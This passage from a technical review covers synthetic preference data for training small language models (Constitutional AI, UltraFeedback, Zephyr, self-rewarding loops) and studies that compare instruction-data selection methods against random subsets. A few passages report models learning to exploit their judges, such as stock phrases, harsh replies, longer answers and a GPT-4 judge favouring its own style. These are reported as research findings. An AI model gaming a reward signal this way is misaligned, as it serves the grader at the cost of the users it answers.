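If the judge overlooked the refrigerator and gave the paneer dinner 5 for following instructions, the paneer dinner would tie with the stew at 4.5. Pairing the best response with the worst would then require a tie-break, which might select the wrong dinner.

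### AI comparison under written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's comparisons of responses, guided by written principles. Lambert describes this as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, well above the size of small language models.

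The prompts were 182,831 attempts to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. A model first answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A model fine-tuned on these rewrites then wrote two responses to each prompt, which formed a preference pair.

A separate model then acted as the judge. Its prompt contained the conversation, one of 16 comparison principles, and the responses as options (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". One principle asked which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two letters were normalised to sum to 1 and used as the label. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for (A) and 0.2 for (B) would give a label of 0.75 in favour of (A).

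These soft labels worked much better than rounding each verdict to 0 or 1. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that a verdict of 0.99 counted as 0.6. This method keeps doubtful verdicts in the data and treats confident ones as weak evidence.

They trained a reward model on the AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At Lambert's 2026 rates, the human labels would cost at least $135,000 and the AI labels less than $1,900.

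Label errors arise when the principle is vague or the judge applies it badly. Drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one throughout. Students could still pick up habits that the judge rewarded. With too much training, they became overly harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. Human labels had a similar problem, since crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier work had rewarded evasive answers.

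A more recent variation is the rubric, a list of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert dates its rise to late 2024 and 2025. A rubric for the dinner request could require that every ingredient keep without refrigeration, which a judge scoring general helpfulness might not check.

### Many models and one strong judge

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to provide preference pairs that covered general chat and came from more than one model. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including Evol-Instruct data and conversations shared by users. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to be truthful, to vary its behaviour further.

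GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on the four aspects used in the dinner example. Its instructions defined each score and required a written reason. GPT-4 received all four responses together, which Cui and colleagues expected to make the scores more consistent.

GPT-4 also read each response separately and gave it a single overall score. Reward models trained on the overall scores and on the aspect scores performed about equally on three tests of human preference. On a fourth, the model trained on aspect scores was more accurate, at 65.2% against 62.0%. GPT-4 had assigned the aspect scores while reading responses side by side, so either that or the separate aspects could explain the difference.

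If every good answer came from one model family, a student model could learn that family's style instead of what made the answers good. To prevent this, the pool of models included several sizes of the same family, so that similar writing appeared at different levels of quality.

The defence is partial because, with four models drawn from 17 for each prompt, GPT-4 still judged one of its own answers about 24% of the time. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge the usual biases of LLM judges.

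To check the labels, three students compared the responses in 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three chat test sets. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance, since a tie was a third possible label. The students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a student about as often as another student did, but many pairs were still disputed. Later inspections of the public dataset also found outright errors in the scores.

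Judging at this scale costs much more than reading the probability of a letter. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, a later dataset built in a similar way, cost about $10,000, or roughly 3.7 cents for each of its 271,000 prompts. This excludes the cost of running the models that answered.

### Zephyr

The best-known early use of UltraFeedback was to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, pairing the response with the highest mean score with one of the other three, chosen at random. They chose at random instead of always using the worst response because this made the pairs more varied and the two responses in each pair harder to tell apart.

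The student model generated none of the responses, so the data was entirely off-policy. This kept compute requirements low, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with large amounts of human feedback. After SFT alone, the model scored 6.64. One pass of DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs raised this to 7.00, while one pass of further SFT on only the best responses lowered it to 6.19. Contrasting good responses with worse ones evidently helped in a way that training on the good responses alone did not.

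However, GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and graded the MT-Bench answers, so part of the gain could come from a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that Zephyr remained much weaker than proprietary models in maths and coding.

### Sampling from the student, then judging

Pairs made from other models' answers may correct mistakes that the student never makes. The on-policy alternative is to sample several responses from the student and score them with a reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which takes five responses to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

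When the best-scoring sample is paired with the worst, drawing more samples makes the chosen response better and the rejected one worse. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 5 samples lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 lies 2.75 below. Xiao and colleagues found that as the number of samples grew, this pairing stopped improving the student and often made it worse. They suspected that the student overfits to pairs that are too easy. They instead pair the best of all the samples with the worst of five chosen at random.

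This design doesn't need a stronger model to write answers, but the responses and their scores are hard to reuse. Each new student needs new samples, as does the same student after further training. With 60,000 prompts, sampling five responses per prompt means generating and scoring 300,000 responses, and sampling 200 per prompt means 12 million.

The student's ability also limits how good the chosen response can be. If the student answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all five samples will be wrong 59% of the time, and the chosen and rejected responses will then both be wrong.

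Because one model writes both responses in a pair, the student can't learn to imitate another model's style from them. It can still learn to favor whatever the reward model scores highly, which may include longer responses.

### A model judging its own answers

Self-rewarding training removes the separate judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a large model, on 3,200 human-written instruction records and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. The data then came from a loop:

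1. A fixed chat model wrote new prompts, using the Self-Instruct method.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response out of 5 three times, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores.
4. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model, which repeated the process.

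The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. There were no fees for an outside judge, but each prompt required 12 judgements.

The labels depended heavily on the wording of the judging prompt. Before the model had seen any judging examples, it ordered 65.1% of human-ranked pairs correctly with a prompt that awarded points one at a time, but only 26.6% with a prompt that described five quality levels. With the points prompt, judging examples raised accuracy to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 81.7%. But people wrote the answers in that test, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model judges its own answers.

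Over the same two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The average length of its answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552, and the win rates were not corrected for length. The judging prompt may have encouraged longer answers, since its fourth point required an answer to address the question "comprehensively". In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the later models, so longer answers probably don't explain all of the improvement. Gains were smaller in maths and reasoning.

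This design is riskier for a small model because it is usually a weaker judge, and a mistaken belief can affect both its answer and the score it gives that answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also rates its own judgements and is trained on those ratings to help the judge keep improving. The method also explicitly corrects for length.

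*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that as the model improves, its worst answers improve too, so the chosen and rejected responses in each pair become too similar to teach it much. The paper proposes taking rejected responses from the original model and using a next-generation model to help select the chosen ones. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same computing resources.

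The score can also be computed without a written judgement. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which a response's score is its log-probability under the model. This would reverse the usual bias towards longer answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token answer scores −13.9 and a 40-token answer scores −27.7, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

### A larger model against a smaller one

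Developers can also skip judging and rank responses by which model wrote them. Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answer the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, and always labeled the 3B model's answer as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on these pairs matched one trained on Tülu 3's own preference data.

Generating the chosen responses this way took about 6% of the computation that Tülu 3's method needed, and the labels were free.

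The size rule mislabels a pair whenever the smaller model gives the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs. If the labelling errors are random, they partly cancel out over many pairs.

The student can also learn other consistent differences between the two models, such as longer answers or more headings from the larger one. Using models from one family should reduce differences in style, but a developer would still need to compare the length and formatting of the two sets of answers.

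SPIN, which also uses no judge, always marks a human-written answer as preferred over the student's own. Yuan and colleagues point out that it needs a human answer for every prompt and can't improve the student further once the student writes as well as people do. Until then, the student may learn to sound human without becoming more accurate.

### Damaging a good answer

The last design starts with one good answer and adds a fault to a copy of it. A model or a simple program could change the stew's total from 33 g to 43 g, or replace the chickpeas with paneer. The original becomes the chosen response and the altered copy the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suggest "targeted corruptions" of existing data as a way to create useful pairs, but leave the idea to future work.

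This method would require one edit per pair and no judge to rank the responses. The length and style barely change, which removes two of the most common shortcuts. Up to the first altered word, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel in the DPO loss. Only the altered word and the text after it affect the loss.

The label is wrong if the edit happened to fix an error in the original or did no harm. For instance, replacing chickpeas with black beans might leave an equally good dinner. Artificial faults can also be too easy to spot. A student could learn to avoid totals that clash with the figures beside them and still misstate the protein in lentils. Natural mistakes, such as the paneer dinner, are harder to collect but closer to the mistakes a student makes.

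### TaP: preference pairs in Chinese

Most public preference data is in English, and translating it can introduce errors and unnatural phrasing. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead generated Chinese data from a topic tree. They based the tree on the Chinese government's catalogue of undergraduate degrees and kept 724 subjects.

GPT-4 listed types of question for each subject, refined their descriptions and wrote the prompts. It then checked that each prompt was complete, because some asked for a summary of an article without including the article. Another check caught tasks that a language model can't do, such as physical actions. This produced 27,715 prompts.

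Next, 65 models answered every prompt. Comparing every pair of answers would have required 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so Jin and colleagues grouped the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each. They always kept GPT-4's answer to guarantee at least one good response.

Five answers make ten pairs, and GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It then scored them again in reverse order, and the average scores determined the label. Jin and colleagues chose pairwise scoring because scoring answers one at a time often gave similar answers the same score.

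Producing the final dataset of 261,874 pairs requires about 1.8 million responses, 92% of which go unused, and about 554,000 comparisons by GPT-4.

On a sample of 300 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with three Chinese-speaking PhD students 79–89% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 77–80% of the time. Six AI judges agreed with one another about 90–96% of the time. Jin and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence of reliability, but judges that share biases would also agree.

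Self-preference is a particular risk here because GPT-4 wrote the prompts, answered all of them and judged the answers. Its responses appear in 40% of possible pairs, so a student model could learn GPT-4's style as a shortcut.

The results hint at such an effect. Jin and colleagues compared TaP with two existing Chinese preference datasets by using DPO to train five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each from two starting points. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat test, TaP ranked first in all ten comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and in eight with DeepSeek-V3. TaP also had at least 15 times as many pairs as either of the other datasets and much longer responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the topic tree from the effects of volume and length.

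Results also depended on the base model. After SFT and DPO, both on TaP data, Qwen2.5 3B scored 5.81 with GPT-4o as the judge, ahead of Gemma 2 9B at 5.16 and Llama 3.1 8B at 4.80. Jin and colleagues suspect that the two larger models had seen too little Chinese text beforehand.

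## Experiments on choosing a subset of the data

Generating data is cheap, so developers often have more instruction data than they want to train on. Several studies claim that a small, well-chosen subset trains a better model than the full dataset. Beating the full dataset shows that fewer examples are enough, but any small subset might have done just as well. To show that the method of choosing made a difference, the chosen subset must also beat a random baseline, which is a subset of the same size drawn at random.

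### LIMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case for small datasets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a large model, on 1,000 examples and did no preference training. People wrote most of the data. Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction supplied 750 examples, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from a collection of language tasks.

On 300 test prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. But the two training sets differed in authorship, topics and answer length as well as size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

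Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. In line with this, adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in ten test chats from 45% to 76%.

Their experiments on LLaMA 7B are more relevant to small models. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

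- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples produced a model that scored 0.5 points higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples also did better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions.
- **Quantity:** Making the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16 times larger brought no improvement.

The quality filter required a high score from Stack Exchange users, but it also dropped answers that were under 1,200 characters, were written in the first person or referred to other answers. Some of the 0.5-point difference may therefore come from length and style. The quantity result covers only one source, where each additional example resembled the ones already there.

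### AlpaGasus

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested selection on synthetic data. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 records that scored at least 4.5. LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters did better when trained on this subset than when trained on all of Alpaca or on 9,000 random records. GPT-4 judged the answers, comparing each pair in both orders. Three people also compared the 13B model trained on the subset with the 13B model trained on all of Alpaca, using 160 prompts. The subset model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

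Some of the rejected records were broken, such as one in which the response to a request for a company logo was only a placeholder. Other ratings had little to do with accuracy. ChatGPT gave 5.0 to a translation of "Bonne chance" as "Good luck", and 4.0 to a sound comparison of commercial and investment banks because it lacked specific examples. A cut-off of 4.5 keeps the translation and discards the comparison. Such filters can favour simple tasks, where a short answer is complete, over open-ended ones, where more detail could always be added.

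The filter also kept a smaller share of programming records (12%) than of records overall (18%), and the resulting 7B model showed no advantage in coding. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the 7B model scored 40.9 with the full dataset, 36.9 with random records and 38.8 with the selected ones, so selection recovered about half of what the model lost by training on less data.

Chen and colleagues trained models on random sets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 highly rated records, and on all 9,229. The full set gave the best results on all four test sets, but about 6,000 records were enough to match training on the whole of Alpaca.

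### DEITA

ChatGPT's ratings bunch together when it sees one example at a time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, designed a method called DEITA to get finer distinctions:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the instructions of 2,000 Alpaca records five times each, making them more complex in the manner of Evol-Instruct.
2. ChatGPT reads all six versions of an instruction together and scores them for complexity.
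3. A LLaMA 7B model learns to predict these scores, so that scoring a large pool needs no further calls to ChatGPT.
4. The same procedure, applied to responses that ChatGPT rewrites to be more helpful and detailed, produces a second model that scores quality.
5. DEITA multiplies the two scores and works down the ranking, adding a record only if its embedding is far enough from those of the records already selected.

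Multiplying the complexity and quality scores penalises records that are weak on either. A record with 4 for complexity and 5 for quality gets 20, while one with 5 and 2 gets 10.

Liu and colleagues also tested each score separately. They selected 6,000 examples from one of two pools, trained LLaMA 13B on them and evaluated the model on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The cleaner pool had 300,000 examples from the training sets of strong chat models, and the dirtier one had 100,000 from Alpaca, FLAN and two human-written datasets.

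| Examples selected | Cleaner pool | Dirtier pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest DEITA complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest DEITA quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest direct rating by ChatGPT | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Least predictable responses | 4.06 | 1.89 |

Direct rating, the AlpaGasus approach, did worse than random selection in both pools, although the researchers applied it to only 50,000 examples from each to save money. One possible reason is that the dirtier pool contains many FLAN tasks with very short answers. A judge can give a correct one-word label full marks for accuracy, but a student trained on such labels will write poor chat answers.

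In the dirtier pool, selecting the longest responses worked almost as well as selecting by quality score. The two methods may pick many of the same responses, because the quality scorer learned from rewrites that added depth and detail.

The size of these gains is uncertain. In a separate experiment on diversity, a model trained on 6,000 random examples from the dirtier pool scored 4.34 instead of 4.93. If nothing else differed between the experiments, chance alone can change the result by almost as much as selecting for complexity did. Still, the complete method produced a strong model from little data. Mistral 7B trained on 6,000 selected examples scored 7.22 on MT-Bench, and 7.55 after DPO on 10,000 pairs. Zephyr, which used the same base model and about 200,000 conversations before DPO, scored 7.34.

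### Scoring examples by difficulty, influence or length

Other methods use the student itself, or a similar model, to score the data. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the instruction helps a model predict the response:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

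The top line is the average loss per token with the instruction *x* in the model's input, and the bottom line is the average loss with only the response. Before scoring, the model trains briefly on about 1,000 varied examples. The method then selects the examples with the highest scores. The losses below are invented.

| Instruction and response | Loss with instruction | Loss without | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
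| "What is the capital of Tanzania?" – "Dodoma" | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| "Write a story about a storm" – a story about a storm | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| "List three prime numbers" – the same story | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

The story scores high because many different stories would fit the instruction. The mismatched record scores even higher, although it is worthless. A high score is therefore ambiguous. When ChatGPT compared Alpaca instructions from the top and bottom 5% of scores, it rated the high-scoring ones as more complex and requiring more knowledge, but less clear. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high score as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful.

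Some papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, divide perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this can rank two examples in the opposite order. An example with losses of 1.2 and 2.0 has a loss ratio of 0.60 and a perplexity ratio of 0.45, while one with losses of 0.2 and 0.5 has a loss ratio of 0.40 and a perplexity ratio of 0.74. Results from one version may not hold for the other.

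The same paper tested whether difficult examples are also helpful ones. It measured helpfulness by placing each example in the prompt as a demonstration and checking how much easier related examples became for the model. The most difficult 10% and the most helpful 10% shared 10.1% of their examples in one dataset and 14.4% in another, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Over the full rankings, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract describes the relationship as negative. The main training experiments compared the most helpful 10% of examples with the full data and four other selection methods, but not with a random subset.

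LESS selects examples for a particular task. It relies on gradients, which show how each parameter would have to change to reduce the loss on an example. If two examples call for similar changes, training on one should also help with the other. LESS first trains a small add-on to the model using a random sample of the pool and saves several checkpoints. It then scores each candidate *x* against a set *V* of examples from the target task:

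$$\text{Inf}(x, V) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i \cos\big(g_i(V),\, u_i(x)\big)$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>(V)* is the gradient for the target examples at checkpoint *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the update the candidate would cause, and η<sub>*i*</sub> is the learning rate. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so that the candidate would undo progress on the target. LESS calculates gradients only for the small add-on, not for the whole model, and then compresses them so that they take less space to store and less time to compare.

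Choosing the longest responses takes almost no computation. It also gives the student more text to learn from, so comparing subsets with the same number of examples doesn't control for the number of tokens.

### Comparisons with random subsets

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on much larger pools than the methods' original papers had used. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million mostly synthetic examples, and the English part of WildChat, which has over 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and the baseline was five random draws of the same size. The figures are averages over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following, all scored automatically without an LLM judge.

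| Training data | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat | Llama 3 8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Five random subsets | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Highest total loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| SelectIT (the model's own ratings) | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
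| DiverseEvol (examples far from those already chosen) | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP (least repetitive set) | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Everything | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results for the six methods, five were better than the best random draw, all by less than a point, and ten were worse than the worst random draw. LESS was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it 1,000 random examples as its target instead of examples from the tests.

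The random draws differed from one another by up to 2.4 points. A study that compares its method with a single random subset could easily report a gain or loss of that size by chance.

On OpenHermes, 10,000 random examples, about 1% of the pool, gave 70–76% of the improvement from the full dataset. This supports the "less is more" idea that a small amount of data can provide most of the improvement. Because the examples were chosen at random, it doesn't support the idea that they have to be special.

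Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. As evidence, they divided OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and had four of the methods pick the highest scorers within each cluster. This raised the highest-loss method by 4.9 points on Llama 3 and 3.2 on Qwen2, and changed the others less. But even with clustering, every method stayed below the average of the random draws. Clustering evidently offset some of the harm from selecting by score, which supports their conclusion less strongly than an improvement over random selection would.

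*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) used smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and a single student, LLaMA 7B. It compared AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and choosing the longest responses with random subsets of up to 10,000 examples. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on length-corrected AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% as the subsets grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

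They also drew random subsets from the examples that none of the four methods had picked. Models trained on these leftovers usually did worse than all the others. The selection methods therefore pick out more useful examples to some degree, but an ordinary random subset apparently already contains enough of these.

### Selecting from millions of examples

A larger pool should make selection easier, because it contains more good examples. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by selecting 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. The student model was Llama 2 7B. The table gives the average score over the seven tests.

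| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too costly to run |
| Similarity, NV-Embed-v2 embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity, RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Selecting by IFD or perplexity worked less well with the larger pool. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of 200,000 but the top 0.17% of 5.8 million. Examples with such extreme scores are probably more often oddities, such as mismatched or very short responses, than useful training data.

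RDS+ selects examples that resemble a small set of sample questions from the target test. It runs each example through a language model and averages the model's internal vectors for all the tokens, weighting each vector in proportion to its token's position because later vectors reflect more of the text. It then cycles through the sample questions, each time selecting the example left in the pool that is closest to that question. A bigger pool helps because it contains closer matches. On the school maths test GSM8K, scores rose from 20.9 to 33.9 as the pool grew, while random selection stayed at about 17.

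The comparison with random selection is uneven because RDS+ used between 8 and 500 sample questions for each test, while random selection used none. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing data relevant to a known target than for choosing high-quality data in general.

Ivison and colleagues also selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for a mixture assembled by hand. When the sample questions came from an unrelated set of hard chat prompts, RDS+ still averaged 50.4, which suggests that the method can work without samples from the tests. This did not hold with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, where RDS+ averaged 76.1 with questions from the tests but only 67.3 with the unrelated chat prompts, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. In that experiment, selecting with the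 chat prompts gave the best AlpacaEval score of any method but poor results in reading comprehension.

### Answer length relative to the prompt

A study from October 2026 compared simple properties of examples instead of complete selection methods. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, examined four:

- total length
- response ratio, the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens
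- semantic density, which is higher when a response uses rarer words
- alignment, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response

They sorted each dataset by each property, cut it into low, middle and high thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each third. They did this for four properties, two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN) and two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), which made 48 runs, each with a single random seed.

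Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. In all four combinations of model and dataset, training on the top third gave the lowest perplexity on held-out examples. Alignment looked useful in Natural Instructions, but in FLAN the middle third did best. This seems to be because examples with a high response ratio fell mostly into the top third for alignment in Natural Instructions and the middle third in FLAN. When the researchers removed these examples from FLAN, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest alignment barely changed the results for response ratio.

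This is good evidence that response ratio matters more than the other three properties, but it isn't clear that the ratio measures quality. In FLAN, the median prompt and answer lengths were 44 and 24.5 tokens in the top third, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the rest. Based on those medians, answers make up about 36% of the text in the top third and under 3% in the rest, so the top third has roughly 14 times as many answer tokens for the same total length. Since the student learns mainly from answer tokens, the top third's advantage may come largely from having more of them.

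The contrast is also mostly between one-word labels and short passages, so it may not apply to chat data in which nearly every answer is a paragraph.

Perplexity is a doubtful measure of chat ability too. As Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, its perplexity on held-out data got worse while ChatGPT's ratings of its answers improved. Necula and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 score answers to 100 held-out prompts. Models trained on the data with the highest response ratios tended to score well, but the margins of error overlapped heavily.

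### The value of a group

An example's value depends on what else is in the training set, but all the scores so far, apart from the diversity methods, treat each example separately. Suppose two examples teach the same skill, and each alone would lower the loss on a test set by 0.020. Together they might lower it by only 0.021. Two examples that teach different skills, and would each lower the loss by 0.015 alone, could together lower it by 0.030, but a method that ranks examples one by one would choose the first pair.

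Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured this effect directly in October 2026. They define the value of a group *G* by the change in loss on a reference set when the group joins the training data:

$$I(G) = L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid \theta_{D \cup G}) - L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid \theta_{D})$$

The parameters θ with the subscript *D* ∪ *G* come from training with the group, and those with *D* come from training without it. A negative value means the group helped. The usual shortcut is to calculate this value for each example separately and average the results.

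Their post-training experiment used reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The student wrote its own answers, a program checked them, and training made the correct ones more likely. The student, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers built groups of 128 problems with nearly identical average scores but different mixes of topics, then chose among the groups in three ways.

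| How the researchers chose the groups | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9 |
| At random | 34.2 |
| By the average of individual values | 33.5 |
| By the value of the whole group | 35.2 |

With groups of 512, choosing by group value again scored about a point higher than the other two methods. The experiment shows that interactions between examples can matter, but it is a harsh test of individual scores because the groups were designed so that those scores would hardly differ. The gain was also narrow, since with groups of 128, two versions of one coding test accounted for over 80% of the advantage over random selection. The experiment did not test whether group value would help as much in choosing SFT data for a chat model.

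### Why the results differ

The condition of the pool explains part of the disagreement. Alpaca contains many broken records, so almost any filter that removes them will help. Chen and colleagues' filter helped less when they applied it to a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. The selected quarter of that data did better than the full set on two of four test sets and was roughly level overall. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, choosing by quality gained 0.74 points over random selection in the dirtier pool and 0.35 in the cleaner one. The makers of pools such as OpenHermes have already filtered them, so fewer bad records remain for another filter to remove.

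The ranking of selection methods can change with the number of examples chosen. On Dolly, a human-written dataset of 15,000 examples, Diddee and Ippolito found that IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000. A developer who planned to train on 10,000 examples but compared the methods at 5,000 would have picked the worst one.

Xia and colleagues also tried selecting the longest examples within each cluster. Llama 3 8B reached 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, above its best random draws of 54.0 and 54.4. Qwen2 7B reached 58.2 and 58.6, within the range of its random draws. The Qwen2 base model scored almost 10 points higher than Llama 3, and the researchers suggest that weaker models gain more from long texts. None of these tests used an LLM judge, so a judge's bias towards long answers can't explain Llama 3's gain.

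That bias can also explain results from Ivison and colleagues. With 326,000 examples, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval without the length correction, against 43.2 for balanced random selection. On the reading test SQuAD, the same IFD model scored 17.0, against 87.9 for balanced random selection. SQuAD rewards short, exact answers, so a student that has learned to write at length may fail it even when it understands the text. Reporting only the chat result would therefore make IFD look successful despite its poor average score.

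Tests meant to measure the same skill can give conflicting results. Diddee and Ippolito found little or no correlation between results on AlpacaEval and IFEval, and at the largest budget the relationship was almost negative. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset was consistently better than training on any subset.

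Choosing a subset of the data can cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost in dollars for LLaMA 7B at 2024 prices.

| Pool | Rating by ChatGPT | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 4 | 10 | 32 | 5 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 13 | 34 | 111 | 16 |
| FLAN sample (88,000) | 21 | 57 | 188 | 29 |
| Evol-Instruct (196,000) | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

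IFD took more compute than training on the full dataset in all four cases, and DEITA did in three. Using a much smaller model to calculate the scores can reduce the compute needed. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, for instance, calculates IFD with a small GPT-2. Some methods need far more compute. Xia and colleagues gave up on one that would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

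With very large pools, reading every example takes most of the computation. By the formulas that Ivison and colleagues use, choosing 326,000 examples from 5.8 million with RDS+ and training on them takes as much computation as training on about 2.3 million random examples. They found that RDS+ starts to justify its extra computation when around 326,000 examples are selected. For a developer who wants 10,000 examples for one small model, a random subset takes much less computation. Selection is easier to justify when several models are trained on the same subset, and a small model can do the selecting. In a test on 100,000 examples, eight student models averaged 61.9 when trained on data selected with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 63.0 on data selected with Llama 2 7B.

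## Experiments on what a small model takes from its teacher

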